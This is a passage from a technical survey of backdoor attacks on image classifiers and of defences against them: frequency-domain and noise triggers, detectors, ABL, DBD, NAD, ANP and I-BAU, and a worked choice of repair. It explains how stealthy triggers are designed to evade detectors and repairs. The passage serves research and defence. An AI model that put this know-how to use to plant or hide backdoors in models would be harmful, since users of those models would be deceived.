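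Zeng and colleagues used this to build a detector that requires neither the victim's model nor an example of the trigger. They trained a classifier to distinguish the spectra of clean images from those of copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or a faint second picture. It detected 98.5% of triggered images on average over three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it detected more than 99.9% of the images with either of two patterns from Li, Xue and colleagues, one with an L2 limit and one with an L0 limit. The same approach applied to pixels instead of spectra detected 56% of the images with the L2 pattern and none with the L0 pattern.

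The false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the average. Half of the test images were clean, so we can calculate from the reported accuracy that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. In a set of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned ones, a 2.3% rate means discarding about 1,100 clean images, which a defender could tolerate. But when Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs, it flagged about 63% of the clean ones. Further training with 100 clean signs reduced this to about 17%, but the detector then missed more than half of the images with a blended trigger.

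The tests also covered few of the attacks in this line of work. The two patterns from Li, Xue and colleagues were the only triggers with an explicit limit on their size, and neither WaNet nor ISSBA was tested.

Liao and colleagues had already checked their masks for high-frequency traces in 2018 and found almost none, because the average high-frequency content of an image was nearly the same with and without the mask. This doesn't contradict the later result, because the strongest frequencies dominate an average, while a classifier can learn to use frequencies that are normally empty, where even a faint addition may be detectable.

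### Smoother triggers

Blurring the trigger is the obvious way to avoid such a detector, but it makes the attack less effective and lowers clean accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues tried five blurred patterns on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 75.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%. They got better results by computing a smooth trigger from the start. Using a trained model, they repeatedly found the change that would push images towards the target class, removed its high frequencies, and added the rest to the trigger. With 10% of the training set poisoned, this gave an ASR of 97.25% and a clean accuracy of 84.54%.

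Zeng and colleagues also adapted the detector by training it on images with the smooth trigger. It then classified such images with 82.5% accuracy and detected 89.4% of images with other blurred patterns it had not seen. Screening inputs with this detector lowered the smooth trigger's ASR to 19.7%. When they trained the detector on a simple blurred pattern instead, it recognised only that pattern.

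Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, built the trigger by setting a few DCT coefficients of target-class images to fixed values. Replacing a coefficient F(u, v) with a fixed value I changes it by I − F(u, v), which depends on the image, so the pattern in the pixels also varies. The attack needs only poisoned data, and the labels stay correct. The paper describes two earlier frequency attacks, one that left the same pattern in every image and another that needed a clean trained model and wrong labels.

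On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 91.1% for a clean model. Yue and colleagues give the ASR as 95.6% in one place and 91.0% in others. They also compared triggers at different frequencies, before and after blurring the test images:

| Frequencies | PSNR | ASR | ASR after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 31.2 dB | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| Medium (their choice) | 24.1 dB | 91.0% | 86.1% |
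| Low | 21.6 dB | 88.2% | 84.7% |

High-frequency triggers are the faintest and most effective, but blurring removes them. Lower-frequency triggers survive blurring, but the attacker has to make them stronger. Blurring in this form isn't a practical defence, because it reduced the clean accuracy of the model with the medium-frequency trigger to 57.3%.

The drawback is that this trigger, measured by PSNR, changes the image more than the sine-wave stripes of Barni and colleagues do. Its PSNR is 24.1 dB, while Yue and colleagues measured 25.1 dB for the stripes. They nevertheless call their trigger less visible than existing ones. It does score slightly better on structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, with 0.902 against 0.899 on a scale where 1 means identical images.

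The early detectors did no better against this attack than against the others. In a model trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, activation clustering flagged every clean image in the target class and missed 57% of the poisoned ones. Neural Cleanse found no outlier in a model that had learned its features from the poisoned images without using labels.

A trigger placed in the frequency domain can still be detectable there. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) notes that large changes to particular frequency bands can look natural in the image but stand out in the spectrum, and it searches for triggers that are inconspicuous in both. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) uses a classifier trained to detect high-frequency traces as part of the attack. Its trigger generator has a smoothing layer and learns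 to produce images that this classifier labels clean.

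## Training on poisoned data and repairing models (2020 to 2026)

Attacks like WaNet and ISSBA evade detectors built to find a small or fixed trigger. The next defences are therefore designed to produce a clean model whatever the trigger looks like. Some change how the network trains on poisoned data, and others repair a trained model with a small set of clean images.

### Isolating the poison and unlearning it

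A network learns poisoned samples quickly because one simple rule explains all of them. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021; not the team behind ISSBA) measured this for nine attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training set poisoned. Under all nine, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data.

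Discarding the images with the lowest loss isn't enough. Some poisoned images still have a high loss early on, and the strongest attacks need only 50 or 100 of them. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore widens the gap first. For the first 20 of 100 passes, the defender minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

for each image, where ℓ is the ordinary loss and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. Above the threshold, this is normal training. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%, so it never becomes very sure of the clean images. The loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it escapes this correction.

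The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and, for the remaining passes, minimises

(average loss on the other images) − (average loss on the isolated images).

The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the labels of the isolated images. On CIFAR-10, the method isolates 500 images, but the attacker has poisoned 5,000, so at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the training set with the attacker's label. The method can still work because poisoned images usually share a target class, so breaking the link between trigger and target for some of them weakens it for the rest.

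Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. It did worse against patterns blended over the whole image, which Li and colleagues suspect are hard to isolate because clean photographs contain similar patterns. They also increased the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the data:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojaning Attack | Blended pattern | Input-aware |
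|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues write that ABL matches the accuracy of training on clean data. It nearly does when the data contain no poison (88.4%, against 89.1% for ordinary training). On poisoned data, ABL averaged 84.8%, slightly above the 83.6% of the undefended networks, but only the ABL networks were trained with data augmentation.

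A low poisoning rate causes a different problem. If only 150 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, at least 350 of the 500 isolated images are clean, and the network unlearns those as well. Such rates are realistic. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10 and measured an ASR of 100% for BadNets and 94.8% for a blended pattern. One attack, designed to keep poisoned features close to clean ones, had an ASR of 92.2% at this rate but only 30.1% at 5%, so a defence tested only at high rates may not have been tested against that attack at a rate where it works well.

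### Learning features without labels

In ordinary training, the network learns its features and their links to the labels at the same time, so it can build a feature for the trigger and tie it to the target class. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, separate the two. Their method, DBD, has three stages:

1. Remove all the labels and train the feature-extracting layers, with weights w_c, to minimise Σ L₁(xᵢ; w_c). Here L₁ is a self-supervised loss, which is low when the network gives similar features to randomly altered copies of the same image.
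2. Freeze those layers, restore the labels, and train the final layers to minimise Σ L₂(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L₂ is a loss designed for data with wrong labels. Rank the images by this loss.
3. Keep the labels of the half with the lowest loss, remove the labels of the other half, and train the whole network on both halves with a method for partly labelled data.

After the first stage, a triggered frog has features like those of other frogs, because nothing has connected the trigger to "truck". In the second stage, its "truck" label therefore looks like a mistake and produces a high loss. The filter doesn't have to be precise, because images that lose their labels are still useful for training. On CIFAR-10, it removes the labels of 25,000 images to neutralise perhaps 2,500 poisoned ones.

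| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR, no defence | ASR, DBD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.96% | 94.92% | 92.41% |
| Blended pattern | 98.25% | 1.73% | 94.14% | 92.18% |
| WaNet | 98.64% | 0.39% | 94.29% | 91.20% |
| Label-consistent | 99.33% | 0.01% | 94.90% | 89.67% |

Huang and colleagues say that DBD reduces accuracy by less than two points against attacks with wrong labels, but accuracy fell by 2.5 points for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet. It fell by 5.2 points against the label-consistent attack. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy stayed within about a point of the undefended network's.

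The first stage is essential. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training and kept the rest, the ASR was at least 98% for every attack. The first two stages alone reduced the BadNets ASR to 5.1%, but accuracy was only 82.3%, so the third stage mainly restores accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the entire clean dataset and knows the network's design. This attacker computed a trigger that makes poisoned images cluster together even in self-supervised features. The attack had an ASR of 99.7% without a defence and 1.0% against DBD. The defence probably worked because the defender's network starts from different random weights and learns different features. But this is only one adaptive attack, and they left out existing attacks on self-supervised learning itself, on the grounds that the attacker would have to control more than the data.

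DBD also worked when another team tested it. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) ran it against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and measured attack success rates between 1% and 2%, with accuracy losses of 2.3 to 3.7 points. Its main drawback was speed. DBD took 5.3 hours on average, compared with 52 minutes for the paper's own method, which also kept accuracy higher.

Like ABL and DBD, *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) needs no images known to be clean. It aims to find poisoned samples at any poisoning rate. Its method is roughly the reverse of ABL's. It makes the backdoored network unlearn the samples identified as clean and then retrains it on the rest, which turns the network into a detector of poisoned samples.

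### Repairing a finished model

These methods all need the training data, so someone who downloads a model can't use them. The early repair methods, fine-tuning and fine-pruning, often left the backdoor in place. Three later methods try to remove it in other ways.

**Neural Attention Distillation (NAD)** comes from the same researchers as ABL. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, first fine-tune a copy of the model on clean images. They call this copy the teacher. They then fine-tune the original, the student, so that its layers respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher's do. If F_c is the output of channel c in some layer, the attention map

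A = Σ_c |F_c|²

shows how strongly the layer responds at each position in the image. With A_T and A_S for the teacher's and student's maps, the student minimises

loss(f_S(x), y) + β · Σ_layers ‖ A_T / ‖A_T‖ − A_S / ‖A_S‖ ‖,

where β sets the strength of the second term.

The teacher usually still has part of the backdoor, but the student that copies it loses more of the backdoor than the teacher did. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the map adds up all the channels, so the backdoor's channels receive corrections even when the clean images don't activate them.

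With 2,500 clean images, NAD reduced the average ASR of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 37.4%. With 500 images, NAD left an ASR of 35.9% and lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, but a defender doesn't know which attack was used. They suggest that the defender raise β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

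**Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP)** looks for neurons that are easy to disturb. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) changed each neuron's weights by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored models made more errors than a clean one under the same limit. The changes activated the backdoor's neurons directly, so most of these errors were predictions of the target class even though no image had a trigger.

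ANP gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights w. The defender looks for the masks that minimise

α · L(m · w) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) · w), with every δ between −ε and ε,

where L is the loss on the clean images. (ANP also disturbs each neuron's bias, which this version of the formula omits.) The first term preserves accuracy, and the second penalises neurons that an adversary could exploit. Finally, the defender removes the neurons with mask values below 0.2 and leaves all other weights alone.

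ResNet-18, the network in the main experiments, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has little to fit and needs few images. With 500 images, the repair took four minutes and lowered the ASR to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4.0% for the label-consistent one. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average and by 3.5 for BadNets.

The settings matter more than these results suggest. Against a blended pattern, Wu and Wang varied ε and the number of steps used to find the worst disturbance:

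| Limit ε | Steps | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

With a high limit and many steps, too many neurons look suspicious and the method can't pick out the right ones. The two failed repairs also have the highest clean accuracy, so a defender who judged by accuracy would choose the wrong settings. Wu and Wang recommend choosing the settings on a known attack such as BadNets, then using them on the suspect model.

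**Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU)** trains the model against the worst trigger it can find. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the repair of a model with weights θ, using n clean images, as

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

The inner part of I-BAU finds the single pattern δ, no larger than C, that causes the most errors when added to every image. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right labels. The repair step of Neural Cleanse is similar, but it searches for a pattern class by class and treats the search and the weight adjustment as separate problems. I-BAU doesn't need to know the target class, and it allows for an attacker with several target classes.

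Alternating between the two parts proved unstable. Over 20 runs, the ASR varied widely and fell erratically. A change to the weights also changes which pattern is worst, and simple alternation ignores this. If H(δ, θ) is the average loss above, I-BAU updates the weights using

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ,

where the second term estimates how the worst pattern will respond to the update.

Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU usually matched or beat the best of six other defences and still worked with 100 clean images, when all six failed. Against attacks with one target, it was also more than 13 times as fast as the fastest of the six. If the final loss is close to zero, the model resists every added pattern of size up to C on the clean images. This doesn't cover a warp or a sample-specific trigger, because neither adds the same δ to every image. Only experiments can show whether I-BAU removes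 them.

### Comparing the repairs

The original papers don't agree even about the older methods. Li and colleagues tested NAD on a small network called WideResNet-16-1, while Wu and Wang tested ANP on ResNet-18. Each team ran six attacks, and four were the same. The table gives the average ASR after repair, with the loss of clean accuracy in points:

| Repair | WideResNet-16-1, 2,500 clean images | ResNet-18, 500 clean images |
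|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% (2.9) | 12.4% (3.5) |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0% (3.0) | 21.3% (2.0) |
| Mode connectivity repair | 25.6% (3.7) | 16.3% (7.7) |
| The team's own method | NAD: 7.2% (2.7) | ANP: 1.2% (1.5) |

Mode connectivity repair uses clean images to find a path between the weights of two backdoored models, then selects a model on that path. All three older methods did better in the second column, with a fifth as many clean images. On the four shared attacks, fine-pruning left an average ASR of 74% in one study and 19% in the other. Li and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the small number of neurons in their network's last convolutional layer, where the same neurons seem to handle both clean images and the trigger. Because results for the same method differ so much between the studies, the two columns don't show that ANP is six times as good as NAD.

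NAD has also done worse in later tests. In the ABL experiments, it left an average ASR of 20.4% over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and 68.7% for the input-aware attack on traffic signs. Huang and colleagues tested it with 5% of the clean training data and its best settings for each attack. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 1% and 10%, but accuracy fell by up to 4.5 points. On the ImageNet subset, WaNet still had an ASR of 31.4%, and the accuracy of the model poisoned with a blended pattern fell by 11 points. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, criticise NAD for the ASR it leaves and the accuracy it loses. Their version also matches the relations between attention maps from different layers.

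Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *BackdoorBench*, a common test bed, because researchers usually compare new methods with only a few others, on few networks and datasets. They ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates, on four networks and four datasets. They report 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations, so a method's average may depend on which runs are missing. The benchmark also groups defences by what they require. ABL and DBD need the poisoned dataset, while NAD, ANP and I-BAU need the model and some clean images, so a single ranking of all five would compare methods that solve different problems.

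Newer attacks make the choice of test cases matter even more. Tajalli and colleagues include DFBA, which changes a single channel in each layer of a finished model. On CIFAR-10 its ASR was 100%, with a clean accuracy of 94.3%. DFBA poisons no data, so ABL and DBD can't counter it. Pruning is easier when a backdoor depends on a few unusual neurons. Another attack, Grond, is designed to avoid leaving conspicuous neurons or channels, and by the measures Tajalli and colleagues used, it mostly succeeded. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 92.9% at the higher of two poisoning rates. They found that defences can exploit some of the traces an attack leaves, but that an attack that beats a particular defence may still leave traces.

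### Whether the backdoor is really gone

A low ASR after repair shows that the backdoor rarely works with the model's current weights. It doesn't show how easily further training would bring the backdoor back, which matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune the repaired model for another task.

Training too long with NAD can undo some of the repair, even though every training image is clean. Li and colleagues normally stop after a few passes over the clean images. When they continued for 20 passes, the student began to overfit to its teacher, which still had part of the backdoor. They recommend stopping when accuracy on separate clean images no longer improves.

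An experiment in the ABL paper shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on data that is nearly harmless to a new network. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on data with 10% BadNets poison, then discarded the most suspicious 20% of the images. A new network trained on the remaining images had an ASR of 11.2%, close to chance for ten classes. The original network still had an ASR of 99.1% after they fine-tuned all its layers on the same images.

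NAD, ANP and I-BAU all start from the backdoored weights, and ANP leaves most of them unchanged. Some of what the network learned about the trigger may survive the repair, in which case a few new poisoned samples could restore the backdoor faster than they would plant one in a clean model. A fair test should train the repaired model a little further, with and without poisoned samples, and train a clean model the same way for comparison.

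### A worked choice

Suppose a team has a ResNet-18 of unknown origin and 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, but not the training data. The team can't use ABL, DBD, spectral signatures or activation clustering, because these methods need the training data. It can use Neural Cleanse, NAD, ANP and I-BAU. BackdoorBench also lists CLP, a pruning method that needs only the model.

Defenders should hold back some images for testing, say 500, and use 2,000 for repair. If accuracy on the 500 is 94%, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, which is larger than ANP's average loss of accuracy. Comparing the original and repaired models image by image measures that loss more precisely.

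The team can look for signs of a backdoor with Neural Cleanse. If it finds one class with an unusually small mask, a patch trigger is likely. If it finds no such class, a patch is less likely, but a warp or a sample-specific pattern is still possible. The team can also disturb the neurons, as ANP does, and count which classes the clean images move to. If a large majority move to one class, that is suspicious but isn't proof, since the errors of Wu and Wang's clean model also leaned towards one class.

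The team can't measure the ASR of a trigger they have never seen, but they can plant a few backdoors of their own in copies of the model, including a patch, a blended pattern and a warp, and use these to choose the settings for ANP and I-BAU. About 450 of the 500 held-out images will be outside any one target class. If adding a planted trigger to these 450 images never activates its backdoor after repair, that backdoor's true ASR is probably below 0.7%. This would show that the settings work on this network for those triggers. It would be weaker evidence about the supplier's backdoor, which may have been in the weights since the start of training.

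**Repairing the suspect model.** ANP is a sensible first choice because it takes minutes, worked with only 500 images in Wu and Wang's tests and changes few weights. A small drop in accuracy doesn't mean the repair worked, as the failed ANP runs show. The team can then apply I-BAU to another copy of the suspect model and compare the two repaired models' predictions on the inputs they receive in use. Any input that only one of them assigns to the suspected target class is worth inspecting.

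If the team plans to fine-tune the model later, they should also fine-tune the repaired rehearsal copies and measure the attack success rate (ASR) again. If a planted backdoor returns, that would be a reason to reject that repair.

The team could also discard the supplier's model and train its own on the 2,500 images. The new model can't inherit the supplier's backdoor, but the networks Li and colleagues trained on that many images reached only 61% to 65% accuracy. If the team can't accept the risk of a hidden backdoor, it needs more trusted data, because none of these repairs can rule one out.

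## Noise as the trigger (2024 to 2026)

In *NoiseAttack*, Miah, Icer and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor triggered by random grain over the whole picture. The strength of the grain determines which wrong label the network gives. Defences that search for a trigger usually look for one pattern that works on many images, and this backdoor has no such pattern. The noise trigger that Chen and colleagues used in 2017, by contrast, was one fixed image.

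### How NoiseAttack builds the training data

White Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. "White" means that the noise is equally strong at every frequency. To see why, let w[n] be the noise at pixel n. Different pixels are independent, so the average of w[n] · w[n+k] is s² when k = 0 and zero otherwise. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of those averages,

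P(f) = Σₖ s² δ[k] e^(−2πifk) = s²,

where δ[k] is 1 when k = 0 and 0 otherwise. The spectrum is flat, and its height depends only on s. Miah and colleagues write that it is directly proportional to the standard deviation, but their own equation gives the square, so raising s from 5 to 10 quadruples the power. For colour images, they add the same number to a pixel's red, green and blue values, which makes the noise grey.

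In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the victim class is "airplane" and the targets are "bird" and "cat". The training data have four parts:

1. Clean images with their normal labels.
2. Airplanes with noise of s = 5, labelled "bird".
3. Airplanes with noise of s = 10, labelled "cat".
4. Images of the other nine classes with noise of both strengths, labelled correctly.

Without the fourth part, noise alone would predict "bird" or "cat", and the network would probably give those labels to any grainy photograph. The correctly labelled noisy images make the network use both the object and the noise level, much as WaNet's extra images made a network learn one particular warp. Miah and colleagues call the attack sample-specific because it affects only the victim class. It is also sample-specific in the more common sense that the pixel pattern differs between images.

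They assume an attacker who has access to the data and the training schedule but can't change the architecture or the loss function. They don't make clear whether their poisoning rate includes the noisy images with correct labels. If the rate means that the attacker uses 10% of every class at both noise levels, the training set contains 1,000 mislabelled airplanes and 9,000 noisy images with correct labels. Few people who only contribute data could supply that many. The mislabelled images are also easy to recognise, because each shows an airplane labelled "bird" or "cat".

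Using a trigger's strength to select the target is an older idea than NoiseAttack, although Miah and colleagues describe their attack as the first of its kind. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack, One-to-N, which changes the pixels in a small corner square by different amounts for different targets. Hou, Hua and colleagues' own attack also has several targets, and it hides photographs of each target class in other images. NoiseAttack adds a trigger that covers the whole image and has no fixed pattern.

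### Success rates

Miah and colleagues measure the attack success rate (ASR) only on the victim class, then average the rates for the different targets. They also report confusion, the share of noisy victim images that the network assigns to the wrong one of the two targets. The table gives the average ASR for a network called VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with confusion in brackets:

| Victim class | Noise levels | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
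|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5 and 7.5 | 53.0% (26.6%) | 80.6% (9.5%) | 81.4% (12.3%) |
| Airplane | 5 and 10 | 46.5% (10.2%) | 87.8% (3.8%) | 91.3% (2.8%) |
| Airplane | 5 and 12.5 | 35.2% (2.5%) | 71.7% (21.4%) | 89.4% (1.5%) |
| Truck | 5 and 7.5 | 39.9% (27.6%) | 80.0% (14.1%) | 87.4% (11.9%) |
| Truck | 5 and 10 | 39.1% (17.6%) | misprinted | 91.6% (2.3%) |
| Truck | 5 and 12.5 | 66.2% (9.7%) | 90.5% (2.1%) | 90.4% (2.1%) |

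The average over the available settings is 47% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 82% at 5% and 89% at 10%. (The missing entry repeats the row above it in the original.)

At 1% poisoning, the attack fails in two ways. With airplanes at noise levels 5 and 7.5, the network classifies about 80% of the noisy images as one of the two target classes, but a third of those get the wrong target. It has learned to treat noisy airplanes differently but often confuses the two levels. With levels 5 and 12.5, it rarely confuses the targets, but it assigns more than 60% of the noisy airplanes to neither. Miah and colleagues conclude that the attack works slightly less well when the levels are close together. That holds at 10% poisoning, but at 1% the widest gap gives the lowest ASR for airplanes and the highest for trucks. Repeated runs would show how much of this is due to chance.

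On CIFAR-10, three networks had average ASRs between 91% and 93%. The rates were above 99% on handwritten digits and 86% on 100 classes from ImageNet. These are the best results over a range of test strengths, and the best strength often differed from the one used in training. For one network trained on levels 5 and 10, the attack worked best at 5 and 13. An attacker with a copy of the victim's model could test the same range of strengths, but someone who only supplies data would have to guess the best ones using a substitute model.

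More targets require more levels within the same range. The ASR was 97.2% with one target, 93.2% with two, 91.5% with three and 77.2% with four. Confusion rose from 0.75% with two targets to 6.6% with four, though another table gives 2.15% for what seems to be the same two-target experiment. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), the average ASR also fell, from 97.5% for one target to 83.7% for five and 66.0% for fifty, but confusion between triggers stayed below 0.4%. More targets can therefore weaken an attack even when the model rarely confuses triggers.

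Miah and colleagues also compared a one-target version with three older attacks, at a poisoning rate of 10%:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.9% | 96.8% |
| Blended pattern | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| WaNet | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| NoiseAttack | 91.9% | 97.2% |

CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test airplanes, so the lead over BadNets is about four images and could easily be chance. Miah and colleagues also altered the older attacks by restricting them to one victim class. Huang and colleagues had measured 94.1% clean accuracy for a blended pattern on CIFAR-10 with their own set-up, so the 76.5% figure is weak evidence of how the original attack performs. The tables also omit the accuracy of an unpoisoned network, so it is hard to tell how much NoiseAttack lowers accuracy.

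The attack also worked on a network that locates and names objects in photographs. With the lower level at 5, raising the higher level from 10 to 15 increased the average ASR from 93.0% to 94.2% and reduced confusion from 2.9% to 1.2%. Raising it to 20 brought little further improvement.

### Three older defences

Miah and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Neural Cleanse didn't reconstruct the noise, STRIP scores were similar for clean and triggered inputs, and the heat maps for clean and noisy images looked alike. They present these results as pictures and charts but don't report detection or false alarm rates. The caption under the STRIP chart describes an unrelated experiment on a text model.

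All three failures are plausible. A heat map can't single out a trigger that covers the whole image. NoiseAttack has no small patch for Neural Cleanse to find, and it affects only one class, which hinders both Neural Cleanse and STRIP. STRIP's blending also changes the noise level. If a blend gives each photograph half the weight, noise of strength 10 drops to 5, which is the level for the other target.

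These tests show that NoiseAttack exploits some known weaknesses of defences from 2019 and earlier. They don't cover methods that train on the poisoned data, such as Anti-Backdoor Learning, or later repair methods such as Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

### Can a network read the noise level?

Weak noise is harder to see, but several weak noise levels have to lie close together, so the network may need more poisoned images to learn to tell them apart.

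Suppose first that the image is a uniform grey, so that any variation in it is noise. The natural estimate of s² is the average of the squared noise values. For n independent draws, this estimate has a standard deviation of

s² · √(2/n).

A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 draws, since the three colours share the same noise, so the variance estimate is typically off by √(2/1,024), or about 4.4%. The variance is 25 ± 1.1 for s = 5 and 100 ± 4.4 for s = 10, so the two levels are easy to tell apart. Even levels 10 and 12, the closest pair in the four-target experiment, have variances of 100 and 144, and a well-placed threshold between them would misclassify only about 2 flat images in 100,000.

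The sharp drop with four targets must therefore have another cause, and the content of the photographs is an obvious candidate. A network sees the noise and the scene together. It can partly separate them by comparing neighbouring pixels, because the scene often changes little from one pixel to the next. If each pixel has independent noise, the difference between two neighbours has a noise variance of 2s². Here is an invented example:

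| Part of the picture | Variance from the scene | Total with s = 5 | Total with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth sky | 4 | 54 | 204 |
| Grass | 900 | 950 | 1,100 |

The stronger noise nearly quadruples the total in the sky but adds 16% in the grass, and two lawns can easily differ by more than that. A network would therefore estimate the noise best in smooth areas, if the photograph has any. ImageNet images have more pixels to average over than CIFAR-10 images, yet the ASR was lower on ImageNet, which also suggests that the number of pixels isn't the main limit.

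A low poisoning rate makes this harder. The network has to learn a measurement that works across many different airplanes, and at a 1% rate it sees few examples at each level. A fixed patch is easier to learn because it looks the same every time.

### Is the noise imperceptible?

Miah and colleagues call their trigger imperceptible to the human eye, but they don't report a test with human viewers. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) gives a rough check. These values are for the noise before any pixel values below 0 or above 255 get cut off:

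| Noise strength | PSNR | Pixels that change by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.6 dB | 0.1% |
| 5 | 34.2 dB | 5% |
| 10 | 28.1 dB | 32% |
| 13 | 25.9 dB | 44% |
| 15 | 24.6 dB | 50% |

*Flashy Backdoor* (2024), which attacks networks that process video from event cameras, rates a PSNR above 40 dB as very good. White noise meets that standard only if s is below about 2.6, roughly half the weakest training level in NoiseAttack. Noise of strength 10 would look like grain in a clear sky but could go unnoticed in grass, and PSNR does not account for that difference. Nguyen and Tran had similarly objected that the noise patterns in earlier attacks were noticeable to humans.

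Noise triggers might be better described as "unremarkable" than "imperceptible". Cameras also produce grain, especially in dim light, so a person who sees it may not suspect an attack. But ordinary grain could also set off the backdoor by accident. NIST advises that a trigger should be rare in normal use, whereas white noise is one of the most familiar image defects.

A cautious buyer could check for such a backdoor by adding Gaussian noise to test images, a standard way to measure how well a classifier handles poor-quality images. If accuracy on airplanes collapses at s = 5 while accuracy on the other classes barely changes, and most of the errors are "bird", the network is worth a closer look. The buyer has to check each class separately, because an average over all ten would hide much of the drop.

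### Which directions work best

White noise spreads its energy evenly across all directions, whereas a fixed pattern can concentrate it where it has the most effect. According to the statistical theory by Wang and colleagues, the best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean data vary least. These data can be pixels or the features that a network computes from them.

In their main theorem, the clean inputs of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution. Let u be a direction in which they have variance σᵤ². The density of clean inputs at a distance a from the class centre is then proportional to exp(−a²/2σᵤ²). For a poisoned model to do as well as a clean one, few clean inputs should lie where the triggered inputs land. Simplifying the proof, this density has to be no larger than the model's normal error, which shrinks like n^(−γ) as the number n of training samples grows.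 The condition exp(−a²/2σᵤ²) ≤ n^(−γ) gives

a² ≥ 2γσᵤ² · ln n.

The necessary trigger is therefore shortest where σᵤ is smallest. The theorem itself shows that an attack in the best direction succeeds when the squared length of the trigger is above one constant times ln n, and fails when it is below a smaller constant times ln n. Because the dependence on n is logarithmic, increasing the dataset from 50,000 to 500,000 samples lengthens the necessary trigger by only about 10%.

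The condition disappears when there is no variance. Photographs have almost no variance in some directions, because neighbouring pixels are so strongly related that many combinations of pixel values almost never occur. Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that, relative to each dimension's normal spread, WaNet and two other recent attacks changed low-variance dimensions more than BadNets did.

They also tested the theory on simulated data with two classes, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The variance was 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and 20% of the 100 training samples were poisoned. Errors on triggered inputs were lowest for a vertical trigger, as predicted. However, the vertical direction both has the lowest variance and is perpendicular to the line between the class centres, so this experiment can't show which property mattered.

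The theory doesn't cover white noise, which averages zero and spreads images out instead of shifting them in a consistent direction. In a single-channel image, noise of strength s adds a variance of s² in every direction. Noise of strength 5 therefore raises the variance by 1% in directions where photographs have a standard deviation of 50, but multiplies it by 26 where they have a standard deviation of 1. A network can estimate the noise level from directions in which photographs vary little, but much of the noise is in directions in which they vary a lot, where it makes the picture grainier without helping the attacker much.

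*Checkerboard* (2026) derives a trigger for clean-label attacks from a formula, without using training data. A checkerboard changes sign at every pixel, and natural photographs contain very little of that pattern, so it is an obvious candidate under this theory.

### A computed pattern with an adjustable strength

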